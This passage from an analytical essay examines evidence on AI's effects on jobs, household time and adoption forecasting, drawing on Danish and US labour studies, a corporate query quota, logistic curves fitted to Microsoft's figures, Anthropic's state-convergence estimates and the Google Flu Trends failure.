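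The ADP sample isn't typical of the country either, because it has too many large firms and exposed occupations. The gap is larger in that sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them.

### Denmark, where researchers know who uses AI

Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether jobs disappeared at the workplaces that adopted AI, which the ADP data can't show. They compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived, using monthly government records of earnings and hours. The estimated effects centre on zero, even for workers who use chatbots every day or report large gains.

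Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at others. Something other than AI may have caused the decline. Or AI may also affect employers who haven't adopted it, for example because they expect to need fewer juniors soon or lose business to competitors that use it. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss an effect on both.

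The comparison also understates any effect of AI, because many people use chatbots without encouragement. At workplaces with no AI policy, tools or training, about 40% of workers had used one for work and 7% did so daily. At workplaces that offered all three, the figures were 93% and 28%. If AI's effect on hiring were proportional to daily use, the difference between the two groups would be three-quarters of the full effect at workplaces that offered all three. That is enough to detect a large effect, so this understatement alone can't explain the null result.

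Timing might explain the difference between the Danish and US results. The Danish data end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work, while the US gap widened by four points in the year to June 2026 alone.

Data on who used AI also showed changes that didn't appear in average earnings or hours. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work, which could explain why their hours didn't fall. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few people switched to raise the average.

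Lindenlaub and colleagues (2026) linked a representative 2024 survey in Germany to administrative records. According to Bick and colleagues, Lindenlaub and colleagues found that exposure scores only moderately predict which occupations adopt AI. They explain that workers in a highly exposed occupation may still do the work better or more cheaply than AI. This finding about adoption does not show whether jobs were lost.

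### Why more logs can't settle the disagreement

Suppose 100 analysts at a bank have 1,000 conversations a month with a chatbot. Without AI, the bank might have employed 110 analysts, or it might have employed the same 100. The chatbot's usage log is identical in both cases, and sampling more conversations would not distinguish them, because no company has a record of the ten people the bank may have decided not to hire.

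The studies differ in whom they compare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so their estimate includes the effects of any other shocks to exposed occupations after 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard compare adopters with non-adopters, which removes the effects of shocks to a whole occupation, including any that AI caused. Data from more conversations would make the estimate of an occupation's automation share more precise, but wouldn't show whether education, interest rates or AI reduced hiring.

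Some of the disagreement may come from looking at different groups of workers. Hartley and colleagues say that Hyman and colleagues' 2026 study of Californian unemployment claims supports their finding of no significant effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the same study as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a rise in one group can be too small to noticeably change the total. Hartley and colleagues' own estimates were negative for job openings and positive for job losses, though none differed significantly from zero.

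Extending the Danish comparison into 2026 and linking the Census Bureau's business survey to payroll records would both help, but neither would remove the differences between firms that choose AI and firms that don't. If a company gave some branches access to AI months before others, for reasons unrelated to their performance, comparing those branches would be a cleaner test than any amount of chat data.

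### What happened when staff had to meet a quota

Linking use to outcomes also requires that a recorded query represent an attempt to get something done. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail, using a large Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month, so the company ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned anyone who missed the target, and repeat offenders faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

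The order got more people to try the assistant. Another 31.2% of staff first used it in April and 9.1% in May, bringing the total to about 55%. But 12% of active users submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity was low in the first half of each month and surged as the deadline approached. Gong and colleagues had the full text of every query and found that 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work. The real share of filler was probably higher, because a query repeated with a word or two changed didn't count as a repeat.

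In July the company lowered the target to 100. Headquarters announced this in an informal memo, so some branches switched at once while 15 kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year. This let Gong and colleagues compare branches under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per person, or 30%. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall, and the number of other queries hardly changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among more than 500 sales staff.

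An analyst who saw only the query counts would have concluded that AI adoption was collapsing while sales were improving. In terms of the identity, the quota had added conversations whose productivity gain was zero.

The 7% is harder to explain than the fall in queries. If a query takes two minutes, 29 fewer a month would free about an hour, well under 1% of working time. Staff may have used the assistant better once they stopped treating it as a chore, and the number of highly work-relevant queries did rise. Branches that switched might also have changed something else at the time, although their sales had followed the same trend as other branches' before the switch.

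This example comes from one company with an unusually blunt rule, and no public usage index would include its internal assistant. But other employers now track AI use in performance reviews, and many of their staff use products that those indices cover. A classifier would count most filler queries about someone's job as genuine work. Quotas distort the number of queries more than the share of people who have ever used AI, because a person can start using AI only once but can add filler queries every month.

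### The $100 billion value of household time

Most AI use takes place outside paid work, where payroll and GDP data would not record a benefit. ATLAS (Iscenko et al.) estimates that AI could be worth about $100 billion a year to American households if it saved people an average of 30 minutes a week.

The calculation covers unpaid work that a household could pay someone else to do, such as cooking, shopping, childcare and repairs. Americans spend about 17.8 hours a week on it, according to the government's time-use survey. Iscenko and colleagues assume that AI saves between 0.5% and 5% of this time and value each hour at $12.02, a wage that government statisticians use for housework.

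| Assumed saving | Minutes a week | Annual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | $15 billion |
| 2% | 21 | $60 billion |
| 2.8% | 30 | $84 billion |
| 5% | 53 | $149 billion |

The 30-minute row uses the paper's own inputs, which give $84 billion, so the headline figure appears generously rounded. The wage is arguably too low, because Iscenko and colleagues didn't adjust it for the last five years of inflation. At $14.40 an hour, 30 minutes a week would be worth $100 billion.

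This calculation uses none of the 15 million interactions in ATLAS, so the estimate would stay the same if Americans doubled their use of Gemini. The hours come from a government survey, the wage comes from government accounts, and the time saved is an assumption. The estimate also averages that saving over all adults. In the RPS, 55% of people aged 18 to 64 use generative AI outside work. If that share holds for all adults, each user would have to save about 55 minutes a week to produce the assumed average.

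Iscenko and colleagues chose their range because they found little evidence on time savings at home. They cite a study that estimated savings of 43% to 64% for some online activities, such as shopping. But chatbots help mainly with planning, and planning a meal takes much less time than cooking it. The activities that Iscenko and colleagues put a value on also account for a minority of use. Household activities make up 11% of conversations in the Gemini app and AI Mode and purchases make up 5.2%, compared with 26.4% for leisure and 20.7% for education.

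Iscenko and colleagues note that another study estimated the benefit to American consumers at $172 billion in early 2026. This is consumer surplus, the value people place on AI beyond what they pay for it, so it includes entertainment and learning. The ATLAS estimate is similar in size, but that only weakly supports either figure, because they measure different things and the ATLAS range alone spans a factor of ten.

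Output and welfare can move in opposite directions. If someone uses a chatbot to prepare a tax return instead of paying an accountant $200, GDP falls by $200 unless the accountant finds other work. The taxpayer is better off if the return is correct and took less than $200 worth of effort.

### Whether the advice helped

Usage logs can't show whether the answers people get are correct. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that ATLAS doesn't record whether people achieved their goal or how effective the conversation was. They report that nearly half of conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters take place outside office hours, when few professionals are available. People can get an answer at midnight, which is valuable if it is right, but a wrong answer could persuade someone with chest pain to wait until morning, and the logs would record the same topic and time of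 day in both cases.

Users' reactions don't reliably show whether AI helped them either. A tenant who asks how long they have to appeal against an eviction might thank the AI for the wrong deadline, just as they would for the right one, and discover the mistake in court months later. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to contact users afterwards or give a random group access to AI and compare their outcomes with everyone else's.

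Saving time isn't always a benefit, particularly in education, where a student who finishes an essay in 20 minutes instead of three hours may learn less. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that the heavy educational use they see in poorer countries might widen access to teaching, but they acknowledge that research on AI and learning has produced mixed results. Researchers can't tell from a log of homework questions whether a student is getting tutoring they previously lacked or letting the AI do their thinking.

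AI use can also be associated with anxiety about job loss. Hartley and colleagues asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. Each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation. Heavy users may see more clearly what AI can do, or people in vulnerable jobs may use it more. Either way, earlier research has found that people who fear losing their job cut their spending before any job loss occurs, so AI could affect households even where employment hasn't changed.

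## Projecting future adoption from usage trends

To forecast AI's effects on jobs or output, a forecaster also needs to estimate how many people will be using it, usually by extending a curve through past figures. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain. Economists often describe this S shape with a logistic curve:

*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

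Here *A*(*t*) is the adoption rate at time *t*. The ceiling, *K*, is the share of people who eventually adopt the technology. The speed, *r*, determines how steep the curve is. The midpoint, *m*, is when adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows by the most percentage points per quarter.

### Two ceilings that fit the same data

In Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the share of the world's working-age population using AI, estimated from Windows records with an adjustment for phones, rises from 16.3% to 17.8%. Microsoft presents this as growth during one quarter. Rearranging the formula gives

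ln(*A* / (*K* − *A*)) = *r*(*t* − *m*)

The left side rises by *r* every quarter, so two figures and an assumed ceiling are enough to calculate the speed and the midpoint. The table shows the results for ceilings of 40% and 90%.

| | 40% ceiling | 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Left side when adoption is 16.3% | −0.374 | −1.509 |
| Left side when adoption is 17.8% | −0.221 | −1.400 |
| Speed (difference between the two) | 0.153 | 0.109 |
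| Quarters from the second figure to the midpoint | 1.4 | 12.9 |
| Projection after one quarter | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| After one year | 23.9% | 24.8% |
| After two years | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| After five years | 37.8% | 61.5% |

Five years is 20 quarters, so with the lower ceiling the left side becomes −0.221 + 20 × 0.1534 = 2.847, and adoption is 40% / (1 + e^−2.847), or about 38%. With the higher ceiling it is about 62%. Both curves pass through Microsoft's two figures and are only four points apart after two years, so early data can't show which ceiling is right. Because Microsoft's figures are rounded, the true rise could be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.6 points, and for that reason alone the higher five-year projection could be anywhere from 59% to 64%.

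The first test of these projections is Microsoft's figure for the second quarter of 2026, which was 18.8%, about half a point below both. The likely reason for the gap is that Microsoft switched from half-yearly to quarterly figures, so the first two figures are four and a half months apart, not three as the projections assumed. Refitting the curves with the correct spacing gives 18.8% and 18.9% for the second quarter. It also lowers the five-year projections to 34% and 46%, which takes more than 15 points off the higher one. The data still aren't enough to tell which ceiling is right.

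Evidence about the ceiling has to come from elsewhere. Adoption of 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates shows that a country can go well past 40%, but the world's ceiling also depends on how many people get internet access. The ceiling may rise as companies build AI into phones and search engines that people already use. A forecast that gives one curve without stating its ceiling omits the assumption that matters most after the first two years.

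### What breaks a platform's series

Fitting a curve also requires each figure to measure the same thing, and competition can make this untrue for a single company's platform. Suppose 1,000 people in a town use AI and 600 of them use one chatbot. A year later 1,500 people use AI, but most of the newcomers chose a rival and the first chatbot has 630 users. Its user count grew by 5% while adoption grew by 50%, and a curve fitted to that count would suggest that adoption in the town was near its ceiling.

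Price changes can cause the opposite error. If a platform's use starts at 100 and grows by 10% a quarter, it reaches 133 after three quarters. A price cut in the third quarter that adds a one-off 20% would raise that to 160. Fitting steady growth to the first and last figures would then give 17% a quarter, and would overestimate use two years later by more than 60%. Much of the extra use might also come from existing customers sending more requests, in which case the adoption rate would hardly change.

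New models and advertising bring in users who may not stay. The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's index is based on the week of February 5 to 12, when the company released Claude Opus 4.6 and, according to Anthropic, its Super Bowl advertisements brought in many first-time users. Many students were also on holiday. Coursework's share of conversations fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on a break and by 5 points where they weren't. With only one week of data, an analyst can't tell how much of the change since November was temporary.

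Changes in classification can reverse a trend. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude.ai conversations involving computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% between August 2025 and February 2026. Yet the published share rose slightly, from 34% in the January report to 35% in the March one, which used a newer version of the occupation codes.

### Is Claude's change diffusion or migration?

Anthropic's figures on its most common tasks show how hard these changes are to separate. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of Claude.ai conversations in February, down from 24% in November. One explanation is diffusion, with new kinds of users bringing new kinds of tasks. Another is migration, with programmers moving from the chat site to Claude Code, whose activity Anthropic counts as API traffic.

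Either explanation could produce the entire fall. In November, 24 of every 100 conversations were about the top ten tasks. If six of those 24 moved to Claude Code and nothing else changed, 18 of the remaining 94 would be about those tasks, or 19%. If nobody moved but newcomers added 26 conversations about other things, the share would be 24 out of 126, also 19%. Only the second case represents growth in AI use.

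Anthropic attributes the fall partly to coding work moving from chat to the API. In November, fixing software errors was the most common task and made up 6% of conversations, so a small shift would have a large effect. The API figures don't measure how much work moved, because Claude Code splits a coding job into many small requests and the classifier labels each one separately. A job that counted as one conversation in chat might count dozens of times in the API.

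Differences between newer and longer-standing users are also evidence of diffusion. The tasks whose users had joined most recently included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party, while those with the longest-standing users included AI research and startup fundraising. The top ten tasks made up 20.7% of use among people who had joined at least six months earlier and 22.2% among everyone else. Both figures are higher than the 19% for all users, which could happen if each group had a different top ten. Newcomers would then make overall use more varied even though their own use was less varied.

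Newcomers explain only part of the rise in personal use from 35% to 42% of conversations, since in February the share was 38% even among people who had joined a year before. The drop in coursework also accounts for some of the rise. Removing enough coursework conversations to cut their share from 19% to 12% would, by itself, raise personal use from 35% to 38%.

Both diffusion and migration probably contributed to the fall, but we can't tell from Anthropic's published shares how much each contributed. Conversation counts for each product would help, as would tracking the same accounts across products. Forecasters need to know the split because migration stops once the programmers have moved, while diffusion can continue for years.

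### The forecast that US states would even out

In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude use per person would even out across US states in two to five years. Its economists used the index described earlier, on which 1 means use in line with population. They assumed that every state moves towards 1 by the same proportion each quarter:

ln(index this quarter) = *β* × ln(index last quarter)

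If *β* is 0.9, the logarithmic gap shrinks by a tenth every quarter. They estimated *β* by comparing states' scores in August and November 2025. The table converts each estimate into the time needed to close 90% of the gap, at which point a state that started at 2 would score 1.07.

| Method | *β* | Years to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| Simple regression, weighted by size of workforce | 0.76 | 2.1 |
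| Corrected for noise | 0.89 | 4.9 |
| Corrected for noise, weighted by working-age population | 0.86 | 3.8 |
| Typical of important 20th-century technologies | 0.99 | 57 |

The simple regressions can show convergence where there is none, because a state whose August score was too high or too low by chance will probably score closer to its true level in November. If a tenth of the variation between states in August were sampling noise and nothing else changed, the regression would give a *β* of 0.9 and imply near-equality in five and a half years. To correct for this, the economists predicted each state's August score from the make-up of its workforce and used the prediction in place of the measured score. The corrected estimates are less precise. Only the unweighted one differs significantly from 1, which would mean no convergence, and only at the 10% level.

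The correction doesn't account for migration from Claude.ai to Claude Code. The state figures cover only Claude.ai, and the states that use it most tend to have the most programmers. For example, if one state has 20 conversations per person, 10 of them about coding, and another has 10, 2 of them about coding, then moving a fifth of the coding conversations to Claude Code reduces the totals to 18 and 9.6. The ratio between the states drops from 2 to about 1.9, which alone would give a *β* of 0.91, although nobody is using Claude any less. Predicting scores from the workforce would not remove this error, because the programmers in that workforce cause it.

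The formula also assumes that all states will eventually reach the same level of use. But the share of workers in computer and mathematical occupations accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states, and those differences won't disappear in five years. If each state instead reaches its own level, the gaps will narrow quickly at first and then stop narrowing before they close.

Convergence did slow. When Anthropic reran the model with the February data, it estimated that convergence would take five years with weights and nine without (a *β* of about 0.89 and 0.94). The comparable January estimates were about four and five years if the new ones include the correction for noise, or about two years for both if they don't. The forecast was right about the direction, since the top five states' share of per-person use fell from 30% in August to 24% in February. But a single new data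 point moved the range from 2–5 years to 5–9.

In January, Anthropic also gave a rule of thumb based on the Gini coefficient, which is zero when use per person is equal in every state. The coefficient had fallen from 0.37 to 0.32 in the three months to November, and another fall of the same size would have taken it to 0.27 in February. *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), Business Data Solutions' summary of the March report, puts the February figure at 0.29. The trend was therefore off by 0.02, slightly better than a forecast of no change, which would have been off by 0.03. However, the summary gives November's figure as 0.31, and that difference of 0.01 is enough to reverse the result. The trend would then have predicted 0.25, which is off by 0.04, while a forecast of no change would have been off by only 0.02.

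The main text of the June 2026 report doesn't update the estimate, and by mid-November Anthropic hadn't updated the index again. Outside researchers could rerun the regression on the state data released in June, but they would have to work out how much of any change in the estimate came from changes in method. By June, Anthropic had replaced one-week samples with continuous ones and combined chat with Cowork in its main figures.

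### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure of a forecast based on usage records is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, from Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), described it in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). The CDC publishes the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but one to two weeks late. The team took 50 million common search queries, tested how closely the frequency of each one followed the CDC's figures, and kept the 45 that worked best together. They then estimated the share of visits, *P*, from the combined share of searches, *Q*:

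ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × ln(*Q* / (1 − *Q*))

Google's early estimates closely matched the CDC's regional figures. The average correlation was 0.97 for the 2007–08 season, which the team hadn't used to fit the model, and Google could produce the estimates within about a day.

The model then underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised it. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013, its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

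"The Parable of Google Flu" identifies two main causes of Google Flu Trends' errors. First, with 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries were bound to match the flu season by coincidence. The developers had to remove terms about high school basketball, which is also played in winter. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. It began recommending related searches and, from 2012, showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches even if flu cases didn't rise. Outsiders couldn't confirm how much these changes mattered, because Google hadn't published the 45 queries the model used.

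AI companies change their products even more often than Google changed its search engine in those years. A chatbot that ends each answer by offering to do more could increase the number of messages, just as suggested searches increased the number of queries.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues also found that the searches were still useful. A projection from the CDC's own older figures had an average error 36% smaller than that of Google Flu Trends, and combining the two sources reduced the error by a further 25%. A forecaster could combine a usage index with the RPS in a similar way:

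adoption now = last survey figure + *b* × (growth in the usage index since that survey)

The value of *b* comes from past data and will be close to zero if the index adds nothing. This method is a form of benchmarking, since each new survey resets the starting point. The CDC publishes every week, but the RPS has produced only six quarterly changes in work use since late 2024, which is too few to estimate *b* with any confidence or to notice that a product update has changed it.

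### What waiting costs

Out-of-date statistics also cause errors. The share of US workers using generative AI for their job rose from 31.0% to 45.2% in the six quarters to mid-2026, so a forecaster relying on figures 18 months old would have underestimated it by 14 percentage points. A usage index with a moderate bias could easily have a smaller error.

Forecasts have tended to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even if OpenAI's revenue is counted using the accounting that gives the lower figure of about $50 billion, Anthropic's roughly $65 billion brought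 the total to about $115 billion in September.

Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the measured figure was 5.7%. (The estimate of about 20% used earlier is much higher, probably because it counts partly assisted tasks in full.)

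Todd's comparison is somewhat biased towards finding underestimates, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may turn out to be an overestimate. Forecasts also did better when they were checked after a fixed period had ended. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. But the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

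The forecast errors on revenue and mathematics are still too large to dismiss. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the early forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old and new trends. Todd's later forecasts gave recent data more weight and were more accurate. This supports paying attention to data that is available quickly, including usage data, before official figures arrive.

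Fast growth in use doesn't necessarily mean equally fast economic change. Most of the same forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right.

### How to test a forecast

Forecasters should test a forecast on held-out data, which is data not used to build it. The right test depends on whether they are estimating current adoption, projecting adoption a year or two ahead, or predicting AI's long-run effects.

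An estimate of current adoption should predict the next survey result before it comes out, using only the data available at the time, and do so more accurately than a simple extension of past results. That extension is hard to beat for the RPS. Work use rose by an average of 2.5 points a quarter up to early 2026, when it was 43.4%. Adding another 2.5 gives 45.9% for the second quarter, only 0.7 points above the actual result. Sampling error alone puts the survey's figure about 0.7 points from the true rate on average, so a usage index can't do noticeably better while adoption rises steadily. Any advantage would have to appear when growth speeds up or slows down, and a forecaster would need several years of results to be sure of it.

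A forecaster can test a method for projecting adoption a year or two ahead by fitting the curve to data from before some past date and comparing the projection with what followed. Repeating this from many starting dates shows whether the method works or was lucky once. The projections should beat both a straight line and an assumption of no change, and if they come with 80% ranges, about 80% of the results should fall inside them. Those results should come from a survey of the target population, because a projection of Claude's usage share could be correct only by predicting more migration to Claude Code. Both of the logistic curves fitted to Microsoft's figures would pass a one-quarter test once the dates were corrected, so that test can't show whether their five-year projections are accurate.

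Nobody can directly test a forecast of AI's effect on the 2030 economy until 2030. Anthropic's model for that year produces conditional scenarios. In those where AI raises growth to as much as about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. In those where growth is faster than any in economic history, job prospects for knowledge workers get worse. Researchers can test parts of such a model earlier. They could use data up to the end of 2025 from half of all occupations to estimate the link between automated Claude use and young people's hiring, then predict hiring in the other half during 2026. The usage data should make those predictions more accurate than education levels and interest rates alone would. But the result would apply to an economy in which AI assists with a small part of most jobs, and the relationship could change if AI came to do most of the work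 in many of them.
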